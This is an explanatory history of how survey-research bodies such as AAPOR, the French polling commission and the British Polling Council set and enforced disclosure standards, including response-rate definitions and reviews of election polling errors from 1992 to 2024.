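In 1994 Republicans campaigned for Congress on a list of promises called the Contract with America. Before the election, the pollster Frank Luntz reported that at least 60% of the public favoured each item in the Contract. An AAPOR member later complained that Luntz had not explained how he got this figure, and the association began an investigation in January 1996.

AAPOR (1997) says it asked Luntz for basic facts, including the wording of his questions. He ignored the requests for about a year, then sent some of the information but refused to let AAPOR publish any of it, arguing that the results were proprietary. By then he had been discussing his conclusions in public for nearly two years.

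Readers needed the question's wording to judge his claim. Many people support a balanced budget but oppose the spending cuts that would balance it, so 60% support means little unless readers know what the question mentioned. Luntz also argued that the rule did not apply because a client had commissioned the poll privately. The Executive Council disagreed, holding that once a pollster makes findings public, the public is entitled to know the method, whoever paid for the work.

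On 23 April 1997 AAPOR announced that Luntz had violated its code, a step its president called unprecedented in the association's history. AAPOR could only publish its verdict, because Luntz had never joined and so could not be expelled, and it had no power to fine him or force him to hand over his questionnaire.

Luntz later said that he "made money off that incident" because his refusal to share information impressed some business clients. We have only his word for this, but it is plausible, since companies often want the research they buy to stay private and could see a public censure for secrecy as a reason to hire him. The censure might still have discouraged other pollsters from withholding information, but it evidently did not hurt Luntz in the way AAPOR intended.

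### Gilbert Burnham, 2009

AAPOR's next censure concerned a survey of deaths in Iraq, which Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in October 2006. Interviewers had visited more than 1,800 households containing about 12,800 people, according to Daily Research News' *AAPOR Censures Academic over Iraqi Poll* (2009). The researchers used the deaths these households reported from before and after the 2003 invasion to estimate that about 655,000 people had died as a result of the war. Most other estimates were far lower.

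An AAPOR member filed a complaint, and the association began asking Burnham for details in March 2008. AAPOR (2009) later published the list of what it had requested:

- who had sponsored and paid for the survey
- the original questionnaire, in every language used
- the statement that interviewers read to respondents about the survey's purpose
- a full description of how the researchers selected the sample
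- what happened with each household they tried to reach
- how they chose streets, starting points and houses
- how often interviewers changed location because of danger, and why
- whether empty houses and refusals appeared in the counts for each area

These details could have changed how people interpreted the estimate. Interviewers would have found too many bereaved families if they tended to start on busy streets where bombs were more common, and too few if they avoided the most dangerous neighbourhoods. Without the details, nobody outside the project could tell which error was larger.

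Burnham replied that the survey had used standard methods, that the article described them and that the researchers had already released the data. He sent nothing else. He did not say that the information was unavailable, or that releasing it might identify the people interviewed, a serious concern in a war zone. On 4 February 2009 AAPOR announced that he had violated its code.

Some AAPOR members objected to the decision to censure a scientist who had never agreed to follow the association's rules. Others asked why a private association was investigating a scientific article on the basis of an anonymous complaint when journals already had peer review. According to Smith's history, AAPOR had to act because the journal's reviewers had not insisted on the missing details before publication. This is a reasonable defence of asking for the details, but it is less clear that a formal verdict against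 Burnham was the best way to get them, since he still did not supply them.

Johns Hopkins had more power over Burnham and had been carrying out its own investigation. Later that month it barred him for five years from leading research on human subjects, as Daily Research News' *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009) reported. The university had approved a survey that would not record names, but its review of the questionnaires found spaces for names. The *Lancet* article had also wrongly stated that the survey collected no identifying information. The university stood by the survey's results.

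Burnham's employer punished him for putting respondents at risk, not for refusing AAPOR's requests. But the original questionnaire, which was on AAPOR's list, would have shown the same problem. Disclosure can reveal faults nobody was looking for, which is one reason to require it even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. AAPOR could ask Burnham for the questionnaires, but only his employer could insist on seeing them.

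### Strategic Vision, 2009

The third case began with another failed forecast. According to Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*, most polls in January 2008 had Barack Obama ahead in New Hampshire's Democratic primary, but Hillary Clinton won. AAPOR set up a committee to find out why the polls were wrong, as the SSRC had done in 1948, and asked 21 organisations for information about their polls in four states.

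According to AAPOR (2009), Strategic Vision, a polling company in Atlanta, was the only organisation that refused to provide the minimum information the code required. For more than a year, AAPOR could not find out who had sponsored or conducted the company's polls in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, where it got its samples, how it identified likely voters, what its response rates were or how it weighted the results. The committee had trouble with other firms too. Weldon gives a different count, in which 21 organisations answered and three never did, and notes that only seven provided the respondents' individual answers. Researchers need those answers to check a pollster's calculations, but the code did not require pollsters to release them.

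After AAPOR reached a preliminary finding against the company, its chief executive, David Johnson, supplied some of the missing information but nothing on response rates or weighting. He asked for a hearing, which never took place. In Daily Research News' *Strategic Vision in Breach of AAPOR Code* (2009), Johnson says AAPOR cancelled it. Peter Miller, by then AAPOR's president, says in the same article that AAPOR cancelled it after asking Johnson four times to confirm he would attend and getting no reply. AAPOR announced its censure on 23 September 2009.

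Johnson threatened to sue the association and some of its members personally. He told Research Live, in *Strategic Vision chief vows legal action over AAPOR rap*, that he had sent everything AAPOR wanted in June, and that it was asking for "trade secrets". Gallup had claimed in 1948 that polling had no trade secrets. He was exaggerating, since pollsters had then said little about their fieldwork, but AAPOR's code had since required the openness he had described.

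AAPOR stressed that it had investigated only the company's disclosure, not the quality of its work, the accuracy of its polls or its integrity. Within days, the website FiveThirtyEight raised the much more serious possibility that Strategic Vision had fabricated results. It examined the last digits of the percentages in the company's polls, such as the 7 in 47%, and found that some appeared surprisingly more often than others. Over many questions, one might expect each digit from 0 to 9 to appear about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, so an uneven pattern can be a sign of fabrication.

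This evidence suggested fraud but did not prove it. Critics objected that the last digits of genuine polls need not be evenly spread, because the results of close races cluster around similar figures. Researchers then compared Strategic Vision's numbers with known polling statistics, with a method that did not assume an even spread. The University of Washington's *From Fourier to Forensics* reports that the company's results still looked strange.

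AAPOR could have followed its procedure in full and still missed a fabricated poll, because it was checking whether Strategic Vision had described its methods, and a dishonest pollster could describe interviews that never took place. To detect fabrication, an investigator would need to see the original records, contact some respondents or analyse the results as FiveThirtyEight did. The refusal to disclose was still useful evidence, because it showed other people which company to examine more closely.

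Strategic Vision appears to have lost at least one client because of the censure. OCPA, a policy group in Oklahoma, had published the company's survey of what high-school students knew about American government. After AAPOR's announcement, OCPA asked for more information and did not get it. It then removed the results from its website and paid another firm to do a new survey, as OCPA's *Strategic Revision* (2010) explains. But Strategic Vision released another statewide poll in March 2010, its first in six months, according to Research Live (2010).

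OCPA planned to use its survey in public arguments, so doubts about the numbers could damage its own credibility. Luntz's business clients wanted private advice and had less reason to care whether outsiders could check the work behind it. AAPOR's censure was therefore most likely to affect pollsters whose clients needed the public to believe the results.

### Fundraising disguised as surveys

AAPOR had even less influence over people who only pretended to do research. Some organisations send out a short "survey" on a political issue with a request for money. Survey researchers call this frugging, from "fundraising under the guise". Disguising a sales pitch as a survey is called sugging. Both practices make people more suspicious of real surveys, and AAPOR had discussed them since its early years.

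In 1991 the chair of AAPOR's standards committee sent letters to offending organisations and got one reply, which defended the practice. The association's newsletter printed a mock list of the "Worst Dressed Polls", and later chairs continued writing letters with little apparent success. By 1994 one member of the Executive Council thought the association was "beating its head against a wall". In 1999 the pollster Warren Mitofsky proposed naming the organisations publicly, and the following year he gave the committee a heavy box of examples that another member, Helen Crossley, had collected.

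The campaign collapsed in 2001. One group told AAPOR that it had advised its members to ignore the letters because the Constitution protected their right to free speech, and another threatened legal action. AAPOR stopped pursuing the cases aggressively and stopped posting the organisations' names on its website. The chair of the standards committee, Scott Keeter, concluded that the policy was unenforceable. AAPOR's members were also divided over it.

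Fundraisers had little to lose from AAPOR's disapproval because they earned money from donations and did not depend on a reputation for good research. The offence was also hard to define, since some of the letters may have included a partly genuine survey. AAPOR was still receiving complaints about selling under the guise of research in 2013, although the practice had become illegal by then. In 2017 the association set up another committee to recommend action against both practices, and it had not finished by early 2020.

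### The French polling law

In France, the law of 19 July 1977 requires disclosure for published polls connected with elections and referendums. The original version required anyone who published such a poll to name the polling firm and the buyer, and to give the number of respondents and the dates of the interviews. Before publication, the firm also had to file a notice with a new public body, the Commission des sondages (polling commission). The notice had to explain how the firm chose and interviewed its respondents, exactly what it asked and what proportion of people did not answer each question.

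These requirements resemble AAPOR's, but the enforcement is very different. The commission can check how a firm carried out a poll and require the media to publish a correction. Breaking the law can bring a criminal fine, now up to €75,000. The commission's first members came in equal numbers from France's highest administrative court, its highest court of appeal and its national audit court, so pollsters were not judging their own competitors. This made the commission independent but left it short of statistical expertise, and Parliament later added members who knew about polling.

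A legal duty applies to every firm, so a firm can't escape it by declining to join an association. Filing the notice in advance also means investigators don't have to ask for the facts a year later. But a legislature can add restrictions unrelated to the quality of polls. The 1977 law also banned publishing election polls in the week before a vote. By the late 1990s, French voters could read the results on foreign websites during the ban. In 2001 France's highest court of appeal found that the ban violated the right to free expression, and in February 2002 Parliament shortened it to the day of the vote and the day before.

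Two months later, French polls failed as American polls had in 1948. The final polls for the first round of the presidential election indicated that the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, would reach the second round, but Jean-Marie Le Pen, the leader of the far-right National Front, narrowly beat him. The commission had been supervising election polls for nearly 25 years. The election shows that a whole industry can meet its legal duties and still make the same mistake, though it cannot show whether French polls would have been worse without the law. French firms mostly used quota samples, and a notice describing the quotas would not have revealed that the samples were missing Le Pen's supporters.

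A later change to the law shows how a disclosure rule can itself mislead. Since 2016, publishers have had to state margins of error for election polls. For a quota sample, the law lets them use the margin that a random sample would have had. Readers therefore see a precise figure that assumes random sampling, which the poll did not use.

### Certification to ISO 20252

ISO 20252 is an international standard for market, opinion and social research. Representatives of research associations from more than 20 countries spent three years writing it, and ISO published it in 2006. It covers every stage of a project, from the proposal and the training of interviewers to data processing and the final report. It requires firms to use consistent procedures, document them and disclose how they did the research.

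A firm that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the firm's procedures and records with the standard. In the United States, firms could use the CASRO Institute for Research Quality, which the trade association for American survey companies had set up. Its auditors therefore understood the work but had ties to the industry they were auditing.

AAPOR (2011) endorsed the ISO standard, although it does not certify anyone itself. The two positions are consistent because an ISO auditor checks whether a firm follows a documented process, and does not have to decide whether its sampling method is the best available. A firm could therefore follow its process and still predict the wrong winner.

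By early 2011, more than 200 organisations around the world had obtained certification. This shows that some firms found it worth paying for, but not that their results became more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to compare certified firms' errors with those of similar uncertified firms, or with the same firms' errors before certification. Either comparison could mislead if more careful firms were more likely to apply.

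AAPOR also doubted that every organisation needed a certificate. Ethics boards already examined the work of university survey centres, and large government contracts often included detailed rules on methods and disclosure. For these organisations, an ISO audit could add costs without adding much scrutiny. An audit was more useful for commercial firms that nobody else was checking, but those firms could choose not to apply. In France, Strategic Vision would have had to file a notice before publishing an election poll, whereas under ISO 20252 an auditor would have seen its records only if the company had volunteered and paid for an audit.

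## 1996 to 2014: common definitions and a pledge to disclose

AAPOR's 1986 rules made pollsters disclose a completion rate but did not explain how to calculate one, so a pollster could follow the rules and still publish a figure that nobody could compare with anyone else's. In 1998 AAPOR published standard definitions for such rates. In 2014, after its censures had failed to make secretive researchers disclose the missing facts, it began to recognise organisations that promised to publish their methods.

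### A rate with no fixed meaning

A response rate is supposed to show what share of the people a pollster tried to survey actually took part. Readers need it because nonresponse can distort a poll, as it did the *Literary Digest* poll. But by the 1970s, survey firms were using the term for many different calculations.

In 1980 Frederick Wiseman and Philip McDonald gave research directors at American survey firms the same results and asked them for the response rate. *On the Reporting of Response Rates in Extension Research* (2003) reprints the figures for one telephone survey. Interviewers had completed 501 interviews out of 4,175 cases. Other people had refused, stopped partway or never answered, and 426 of the numbers did not work. According to Smith, 40 firms calculated a rate and produced 29 different answers, from 12% to 90%.

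Dividing the 501 interviews by all 4,175 cases gives 12%, the lowest answer. Dividing them by the 575 people who started an interview gives 87%, close to the highest. The firms disagreed about which cases to count, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the survey wasn't theirs. Researchers reporting on their own surveys did have a motive to choose a flattering method, and some chose one as response rates fell.

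Some published response rates were wrong. In the 1970s two researchers examined 36 surveys, most of them sponsored by the federal government, and could confirm a correct rate for only 18. One survey had reported 90%, but the rate fell to 56% once they accounted for substitutes, people interviewed in place of those in the original sample.

The confusion also undermined official rules. In 1979 the US Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys, said it expected a response rate of at least 75%, but it did not define the term. From Wiseman and McDonald's figures, one firm could have claimed to pass easily while another reported 12%.

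In 1982 CASRO, the trade association for American survey companies, proposed a definition of the response rate: the number of completed interviews divided by the number of eligible people or households in the sample. But pollsters often don't know who is eligible. A telephone number that nobody answers might belong to a family on holiday, an office or nobody at all. Smith thought CASRO's report was not detailed enough to ensure that everyone calculated the rate in the same way. In 1996, with response rates falling faster, he proposed that AAPOR write its own definitions.

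### Codes before formulas

Smith chaired the committee that wrote the definitions. It looked at more than two dozen schemes for recording what had happened to each case in a survey and found no two exactly alike, with between 7 and 28 basic categories in each, according to AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2016). A common formula would not have helped while the categories differed, because if one firm recorded a person who hung up halfway as a refusal and another recorded a partial interview, the same formula could give them different response rates.

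The committee therefore standardised the categories first. Its report, published in May 1998, gave every case a final "disposition code", and these codes fall into four groups:

- complete and partial interviews
- eligible people or households that gave no interview, for example because they refused or interviewers never reached them
- cases in which the researcher could not find out whether anyone was eligible
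- cases that were not eligible, such as a business number in a survey of households

The right code depends on how the pollster drew the sample. *What are AAPOR Standard Definitions?* (McPhee and Jackson, 2024) gives the example of a letter that the post office returns as undeliverable. If the pollster wrote to a named employee from a company's staff list, the employee probably still exists, so the case may count as eligible, which lowers the response rate. If the pollster picked the address at random, the returned letter often suggests that nobody lives there, and the case drops out of the calculation.

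AAPOR left some choices to researchers. For example, they may count an interview as complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions, or only if the person answered all the essential ones. But they have to choose the definition in advance, so they can't change it after seeing how many people quit partway.

### One survey, three rates

The formulas use the codes as their ingredients. Let I be the number of complete interviews, P partial interviews, R refusals, NC people whom interviewers never reached, O other eligible people who did not take part, and U cases of unknown eligibility. The letter e stands for the share of the unknown cases that the researcher estimates to be eligible. Three of the most useful rates are then:

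Response Rate 1 (RR1) = I / (I + P + R + NC + O + U)

Response Rate 3 (RR3) = I / (I + P + R + NC + O + e × U)

Cooperation Rate 1 (COOP1) = I / (I + P + R + O)

Suppose a pollster has 600 complete interviews, 50 partial ones, 700 refusals, 500 people never reached, 50 other eligible people who did not take part, and 1,500 cases of unknown eligibility. The pollster estimates that 40% of the unknown cases, or 600, are eligible.

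RR1 = 600 / 3,400 = 18%

RR3 = 600 / 2,500 = 24%

COOP1 = 600 / 1,400 = 43%

All three figures are correct. RR1 treats every unknown case as eligible, so it is the lowest response rate the pollster could report. Of the unknown cases, RR3 counts only those that were probably eligible. COOP1 leaves out everyone interviewers never reached, so it shows how willing people were to take part once contacted. In this survey, interviewers reached 1,400 of an estimated 2,500 eligible people, or 56%, and 43% of those completed the interview. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 24% of RR3. If the pollster announced only "a response rate of 43%", readers would not realise that interviewers had failed to reach nearly half of the eligible people.

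AAPOR defines six response rates. RR2 and RR4 match RR1 and RR3 except that they count partial interviews as responses. RR5 and RR6 leave out the unknown cases, which is appropriate only when there are no unknown cases or when none of them could be eligible. RR6 would give 34% if wrongly applied to the invented survey. Researchers must therefore name the formula they used, and AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) calls a bare statement that "the response rate is X" unacceptable.

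RR3 is the most commonly reported, but it depends on the estimate e. In the example, RR3 would rise from 24% to 27% if the pollster assumed that only 20% of the unknown cases were eligible, and fall to 21% if the pollster assumed 60%. AAPOR forbids researchers to choose e to boost the rate and requires them to explain how they estimated e. They must also provide a table of the final codes on request, so a sceptical reader can try another value of e.

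AI evaluators face a similar problem when a run crashes or a model refuses to attempt a task. They can count the task as a failure or leave it out, and the two choices give different scores. As in polling, a common formula for the score would settle this only if evaluators first agreed how to record such cases.

A well-defined response rate still does not show how accurate a survey is. The error from nonresponse depends on how many people fail to respond and on how much they differ from those who do:

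nonresponse error = share who did not respond × difference between respondents and nonrespondents

If 24% of people respond and their answers differ from those of nonrespondents by 2 percentage points, the error is 0.76 × 2, or about 1.5 points. If 60% respond but the groups differ by 10 points, the error is 4 points, so the survey with the lower response rate is more accurate. Researchers usually don't know how much the groups differ, because they have no answers from nonrespondents. AAPOR's *Response Rates Overview* (2022) acknowledges that there is no consensus on why response rates are so often a poor guide to survey quality. AAPOR still tells researchers to report the rate, because readers need it to judge how large the error could be.

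### How the definitions spread

AAPOR could not require researchers to use its definitions, but journal editors could. *Public Opinion Quarterly*, AAPOR's own journal, adopted them in 1999. By 2020 the journals that requested or required them included the *American Political Science Review* and the medical journal *JAMA*, which gave researchers who wanted to publish there a good reason to use them. Editors could also ask for a missing figure before publication, when the author still needed the journal to publish the paper, whereas AAPOR's investigators had usually asked after the results were public, when the researcher had little to gain by answering.

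The committee also made the definitions easy to use. It asked companies that sold telephone interviewing software to build in the codes, and in 2002 AAPOR released a spreadsheet that calculated the rates automatically. Mistakes in the spreadsheet could also spread to the surveys that used it, and one later version had an incorrect formula for COOP1 in its section on combined landline and mobile phone surveys. AAPOR's *Response Rates Calculator* warns users to check any cooperation, refusal and contact rates from that version or earlier ones, although the response rates were correct.

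The first edition had 27 pages and covered telephone and in-person surveys of households. AAPOR added mail surveys in 2000, internet surveys in 2006, mobile phones in 2008 and surveys of businesses and other establishments in 2011. The ninth edition, in 2016, had 80 pages. Some of that length came from deliberate repetition, which let researchers who ran only mail surveys skip the chapters on other methods.

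Most of these additions concerned how to code new kinds of cases. The tenth edition, in 2023, reorganised the document around how researchers draw their samples, because many surveys now contact the same people by post, telephone and text message. It kept the four groups of codes and the main formulas. AAPOR removed the chapter on businesses because it needed more work, then published a replacement, *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys*, in 2025. Because the codes were separate from the formulas, AAPOR could deal with new technology without changing what RR1 or RR3 meant.

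### Designing the Transparency Initiative

Common definitions were of little use to readers if pollsters did not publish their figures. AAPOR announced its Transparency Initiative in November 2009, two months after it censured Strategic Vision. Peter Miller set out the proposal in his presidential address the following year. Survey organisations would promise to disclose their methods routinely, and AAPOR would publicly recognise those that did. AAPOR would no longer have to wait for a complaint and then press a reluctant pollster for information.

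Only organisations could join, so the promise would bind the employers that AAPOR's code did not cover. More than 80 organisations endorsed the plan at AAPOR's 2010 conference, and nearly all of them later joined.

The scheme took four more years to launch. AAPOR had split the work among several committees whose leaders changed every year, which slowed progress. In April 2012 it handed the job to a permanent committee under Timothy Johnson, a former chair of its standards committee. Johnson later wrote the account of the scheme in Smith's history of AAPOR, so this is largely an insider's version, but he is frank about what went wrong.

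In a pilot test at about that time, most of the participating organisations could not easily meet the reporting requirements. The hardest requirement was to deposit all the methodological information from every survey in a data archive. In a focus group afterwards, participants still strongly supported openness but questioned whether a central archive was worth the work.

Johnson's committee dropped the archive. Members could publish the information wherever they liked, as long as it came out at the same time as the results. This made joining much easier, but an archive would have let researchers compare many organisations' methods in one place, without relying on each organisation's website for the records. People who design reporting templates for AI evaluations face a similar choice between completeness and a workload that evaluators will accept.

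The committee also assured organisations that a member does not have to publish anything about a survey whose client keeps the results private. The member must still give the client the methodological details and encourage the client to disclose them if the results become public.

AAPOR had planned to charge an annual fee. It waived the fee for the first year, renewed the waiver several times and abolished all charges in 2017, partly to help small organisations join. An organisation facing a complaint under AAPOR's code still could not join until AAPOR had resolved the case.

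Ten organisations tried the revised rules in a second pilot from August 2013, and the results suggested that most could comply. The scheme opened to the public on 8 October 2014. Its first member was a small polling centre at Goucher College in Maryland. Johnson, in *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches*, reported more than 40 members soon afterwards, and by the end of the first year there were 78. AAPOR's three journals had also begun to require the same disclosures from authors.

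### What members promise and what AAPOR checks

Members publish some facts with a survey's results and must supply further details within 30 days of a request. The list of required disclosures comes from AAPOR's code and now covers AI. If a chatbot conducted the interviews or a model generated some of the answers, members must say so and explain what checks people carried out.

AAPOR refuses to judge members' methods because of the old dispute over what counts as a good survey. In Smith's history, Scott Keeter, a former AAPOR president, writes that the scheme let the association influence the debate about quality without becoming the "poll police". AAPOR's code takes the same approach and leaves best-practice recommendations to separate publications (AAPOR, 2026).

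To apply, an organisation chooses two of its own reports, and two reviewers check them against the list. If something is missing, the organisation can revise the reports and try again. Later checks, held every two years, can catch a member that has stopped disclosing altogether, but they cover few surveys. An organisation that publishes 50 polls a year would submit reports on about 2 of every 100 polls. AAPOR also keeps the submissions confidential, so outsiders can't see what the reviewers found.

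Members do not have to release respondents' individual answers. AAPOR encourages them to share this data without identifying details, but many survey firms have contracts that forbid it. Outsiders can therefore read how a member weighted its poll but cannot always repeat the calculation.

### Who joined and who stayed out

By March 2020 the scheme had nearly 100 members. Universities and non-profit organisations were overrepresented, while media organisations and commercial firms were underrepresented. Johnson thinks this may reflect the long quarrel over standards between AAPOR's academic and commercial members. Joining is also easier for academic researchers, who usually have to describe their methods anyway in order to publish. A company may regard its methods as a commercial advantage, as Strategic Vision's chief executive did. Federal agencies that run large surveys could not join, although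 a committee representing government statisticians wrote to support the scheme's aims.

The best evidence that members of the Transparency Initiative are more willing to disclose comes from AAPOR's inquiry into the 2016 election polls. The investigators asked 59 polling organisations for information, and 35 replied. According to Weldon, none of the 24 that did not reply belonged to the Initiative. This suggests that the logo helps readers identify pollsters who will answer questions. It does not show that joining made them more open, because organisations that already disclosed their methods had the least to lose by joining. The pollsters least willing to disclose had also not joined.

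Few people used the formal procedure for requesting extra details. AAPOR's transparency committee received no requests under its first chair and three under its second by early 2019. Researchers may have asked pollsters directly, but nobody recorded such requests. If hardly anyone asks for the details, however, members have less reason to keep them in good order.

### The Roper Center's transparency scores

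The Roper Center for Public Opinion Research, the world's largest archive of opinion surveys, designed a stricter system. For years it had refused polls of online volunteers. In 2018 its board agreed to accept surveys that used newer methods, but only if pollsters supplied the respondents' individual answers and a long list of other "core" items. It did not impose the whole list on pollsters who used established methods, because it feared they would stop sharing their data.

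The Center also planned to score each new survey's openness out of 10. A survey would earn 10 points for including the individual answers, 2 for each other core item, such as the response rate, and 1 for each additional item, such as the share of people who started the questionnaire but did not finish. The score is:

score = 10 × points earned / points possible

The Center rounds the result to the nearest half point and ignores items that do not apply to the survey. If 18 other core items and 6 additional ones apply, 52 points are possible. A pollster who supplies the individual answers, 16 of the other core items and 2 of the additional ones earns 44 points and scores 8.5. Without the individual answers, the same pollster would earn 34 points and score 6.5. Members of AAPOR's scheme can withhold those answers and still display the same logo as members who supply them.

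Staff tested the system on one survey from each of 32 organisations and had to settle many small questions. They decided that a pollster who said interviewers chose people at random, without explaining how, would get no credit for that item. If a pollster disclosed more about some countries in a survey than others, the Center would score the survey on the country with the least information.

The labels were less strict than the rules behind them. Scores from 6 to just under 8 would "Meet Requirements", those from 8 to just under 9 would "Exceed" them, and those of 9 or more would "Greatly Exceed" them. The Center would not accept a survey that scored below 6, so even the archived survey that disclosed the least would get a reassuring label. A survey with badly worded questions could still score 10 if the pollster supplied every item. When Weldon described the system in 2020, the Center had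 not yet started showing scores to users, so it was too early to tell whether the scores would persuade pollsters to disclose more.

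## 2015 to 2026: whether standards made polls more accurate

Comparisons of polls with election results show little sign that errors shrank as disclosure spread. British polls were badly wrong in 2015, even though the main polling firms already belonged to a body with disclosure rules. American presidential polls were no more accurate on average after AAPOR launched its Transparency Initiative than before. Openness did help investigators work out why some polls had failed.

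### The British failures of 1992 and 2015

The final polls before Britain's 1992 general election underestimated the Conservatives' lead over Labour by an average of 9.2 points, the worst error on the lead since British election polling began in 1945. The Market Research Society, a professional body, held an inquiry and partly blamed inaccurate quotas. A pollster who overestimates a group's size will set its quota too high and interview too many of its members.

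Pollsters then began weighting their samples by how people said they had voted at the previous election, and estimating the choices of people who answered "don't know" or refused to say. Polls at the next four elections suggested that these changes had mostly worked, according to *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016). Between the two failures, polling firms also founded the British Polling Council, whose rules require members to publish detailed tables of their results.

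Nine members of the Council polled the national vote in 2015. On average, the final polls put the Conservatives and Labour level at 34%, and none of the nine firms had the Conservatives more than one point ahead. The Conservatives won by 37.8% to 31.2% and formed a majority government, although almost everyone had expected a coalition during the campaign.

The Council and the Market Research Society announced an independent inquiry about 12 hours after voting ended. Patrick Sturgis of the University of Southampton chaired it. Nobody on his panel had been responsible for polls during the campaign, although one member worked for Ipsos MORI, one of the nine firms. All nine gave the panel the individual answers from their first, second-to-last and final campaign polls. The panel recalculated every published figure from these answers and got the same results, so it could rule out faulty arithmetic.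 AAPOR had received far less help with its inquiry into the 2008 primaries.

The nine firms chose to hand over individual answers, though the Council's rules did not require it. The panel recommended making this a condition of membership.

### How the 2015 inquiry found the cause

Sturgis and colleagues considered eight possible causes. The most popular explanation was that "shy Tories" had hidden their support for the Conservatives. Another was that many voters had switched to the Conservatives at the last moment.

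Six firms had questioned some of their respondents again after the election. If many people had changed their minds, these second interviews should have shown a much larger Conservative lead than the first. They did not, and the panel concluded that late switching explained at most about one point of the error.

The second interviews could not rule out lying, since a person who had lied before the election might lie again. But two academic surveys, the British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey, had asked people how they voted. These surveys drew addresses at random, sent interviewers back repeatedly when nobody answered, and found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points. If Conservatives were too embarrassed to admit their vote, they should have hidden it from these interviewers too, especially face to face. The panel concluded that the polls were wrong mainly because they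 had interviewed too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives.

Weighting had not corrected this because the error was within the groups that pollsters used for weighting. For example, the polls included about the right share of people aged 45 to 64, but those respondents were much less likely to support the Conservatives than the age group as a whole.

The panel looked for a trait that might explain the difference. Three online firms had recorded exact ages, and their samples had too few people over 75 and nobody aged 90 or more. Correcting the ages would have changed little, because the Conservatives led by about the same amount among people over 74 as among those slightly younger. Respondents were also too interested in politics, judging by how many claimed to have voted in 2010. Sturgis and colleagues doubted that pollsters would find a single trait that explained the whole difference.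 If Conservatives declined polls because they considered voting private, for example, no other trait would fully identify the people who were missing.

The two academic surveys were an impractical model for campaign polls. The British Election Study's face-to-face survey took several months, cost far more than an ordinary poll and still overestimated the Conservative vote. The panel asked pollsters to spend longer on each poll and try harder to reach people who did not respond at first, even if this meant publishing fewer polls.

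The polls' error on the lead was smaller in 2015 than in 1992, so the two failures do not show that the Council's disclosure rules were useless. But the 2015 error was as large as the one in 1970, long before the Council existed. Sturgis and colleagues also compared British polls with those before 212 elections in 45 countries and found the British polls neither better nor worse.

Such comparisons are harder because not every large error is investigated. In 1997 the average error on the two main parties' shares was 3.1 points, almost the same as the 3.3 points in 2015. There was no inquiry in 1997, because the polls had predicted a Labour landslide and Labour won one. Gallup's large error in 1936 also attracted little attention, because he had predicted the right winner.

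### The American reviews of 2016 and 2020

AAPOR set up its review of the 2016 polls in the spring of 2016, months before the general election. The national polls did well. They correctly showed Hillary Clinton ahead in the popular vote, and their average error on the lead was about 2 points. State polls were much worse, with an average error of nearly 6 points, and many underestimated Donald Trump's support in the states that decided the election.

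The committee identified two main causes of the problems with the 2016 polls (Swanson, *Education, late deciders drove problems with 2016's polls*). Many voters in the most competitive states chose a candidate just before election day, and many polls included too few voters without a college degree. Pollsters could address the second problem by weighting on education, but state polls were about half as likely as national polls to have done this, according to Pew Research Center. Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the committee, said in a statement published with the review that most of the causes were "fixable" (AAPOR, 2017).

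The 2020 polls were worse nationally. AAPOR's next task force examined more than 2,800 polls and found that they overstated Joe Biden's lead in the popular vote by 3.9 points. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 4.5 points in national polls and 5.1 points in state polls. The task force's report, *2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2021), describes the national error as the largest in 40 years.

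This time the investigators could not find the cause. They suspected that some Republicans had been less willing than Democrats to take part, but pollsters know very little about people who never answer. The investigators wrote that identifying the reason conclusively "appears to be impossible with the available data", as quoted in The Conversation's *Election polls in 2020 produced error of unusual magnitude*.

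The University of Virginia's Center for Politics saw an advantage in the fact that the 2020 review offered no single fix. The 2016 review had encouraged people to think that one adjustment, for education, would repair the polls. The 2020 review might instead make them pay more attention to how uncertain polls are.

### The 2024 election and the longer record

AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) examined 611 results from 403 surveys that ended in the last two weeks of the campaign. Across all offices, the average error on the lead was 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State presidential polls had their smallest average error since 1944. But the polls underestimated Republicans for the third presidential election in a row.

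Pasek and colleagues also recalculated earlier errors in the same way, so their figures for 2020 differ slightly from those in AAPOR's earlier review. In this table, "error" is the average distance, in points, from the true lead. "Lean" also accounts for direction and is positive when polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

| Presidential election | National error | National lean | State error | State lean |
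|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 | 5.7 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 | 4.8 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +2.6 |

AAPOR opened its Transparency Initiative in October 2014. In the four elections before that, the average error was 2.9 points in national polls and 3.7 in state polls. In the three elections since, the average error was still 2.9 points in national polls but rose to 4.5 in state polls.

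Seven elections are too few to show whether disclosure made polls more accurate, and Trump was a candidate in all three of the later ones. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when he was not on the ballot, the polls' average bias towards either party was no more than 0.6 points. Response rates had also fallen, so errors might have grown faster without the Initiative. Disclosure may have helped, but there is no sign in these results of a large benefit.

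Weighting by past vote probably contributed to the 2024 improvement. The task force asked 86 polling organisations for help, and 24 shared individual respondents' answers. Before any weighting, these samples overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points. Weighting by demographic traits reduced this error to 5.5 points, and adding respondents' 2020 votes reduced it to 3.4, although some samples lacked data on those votes. Most Americans voted for the same party in both elections, so a sample with the right mix of 2020 voters was already close to the right mix for 2024.

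Past vote is a less reliable guide when different people turn out from one election to the next. The polls included too few people who had skipped the 2020 election but voted in 2024, and this group leaned Republican. Even accurate polls disagreed about how particular groups would vote. Some showed Kamala Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others showed her losing them. Pollsters could be wrong about several groups and still get close to the overall result if the errors cancelled out.

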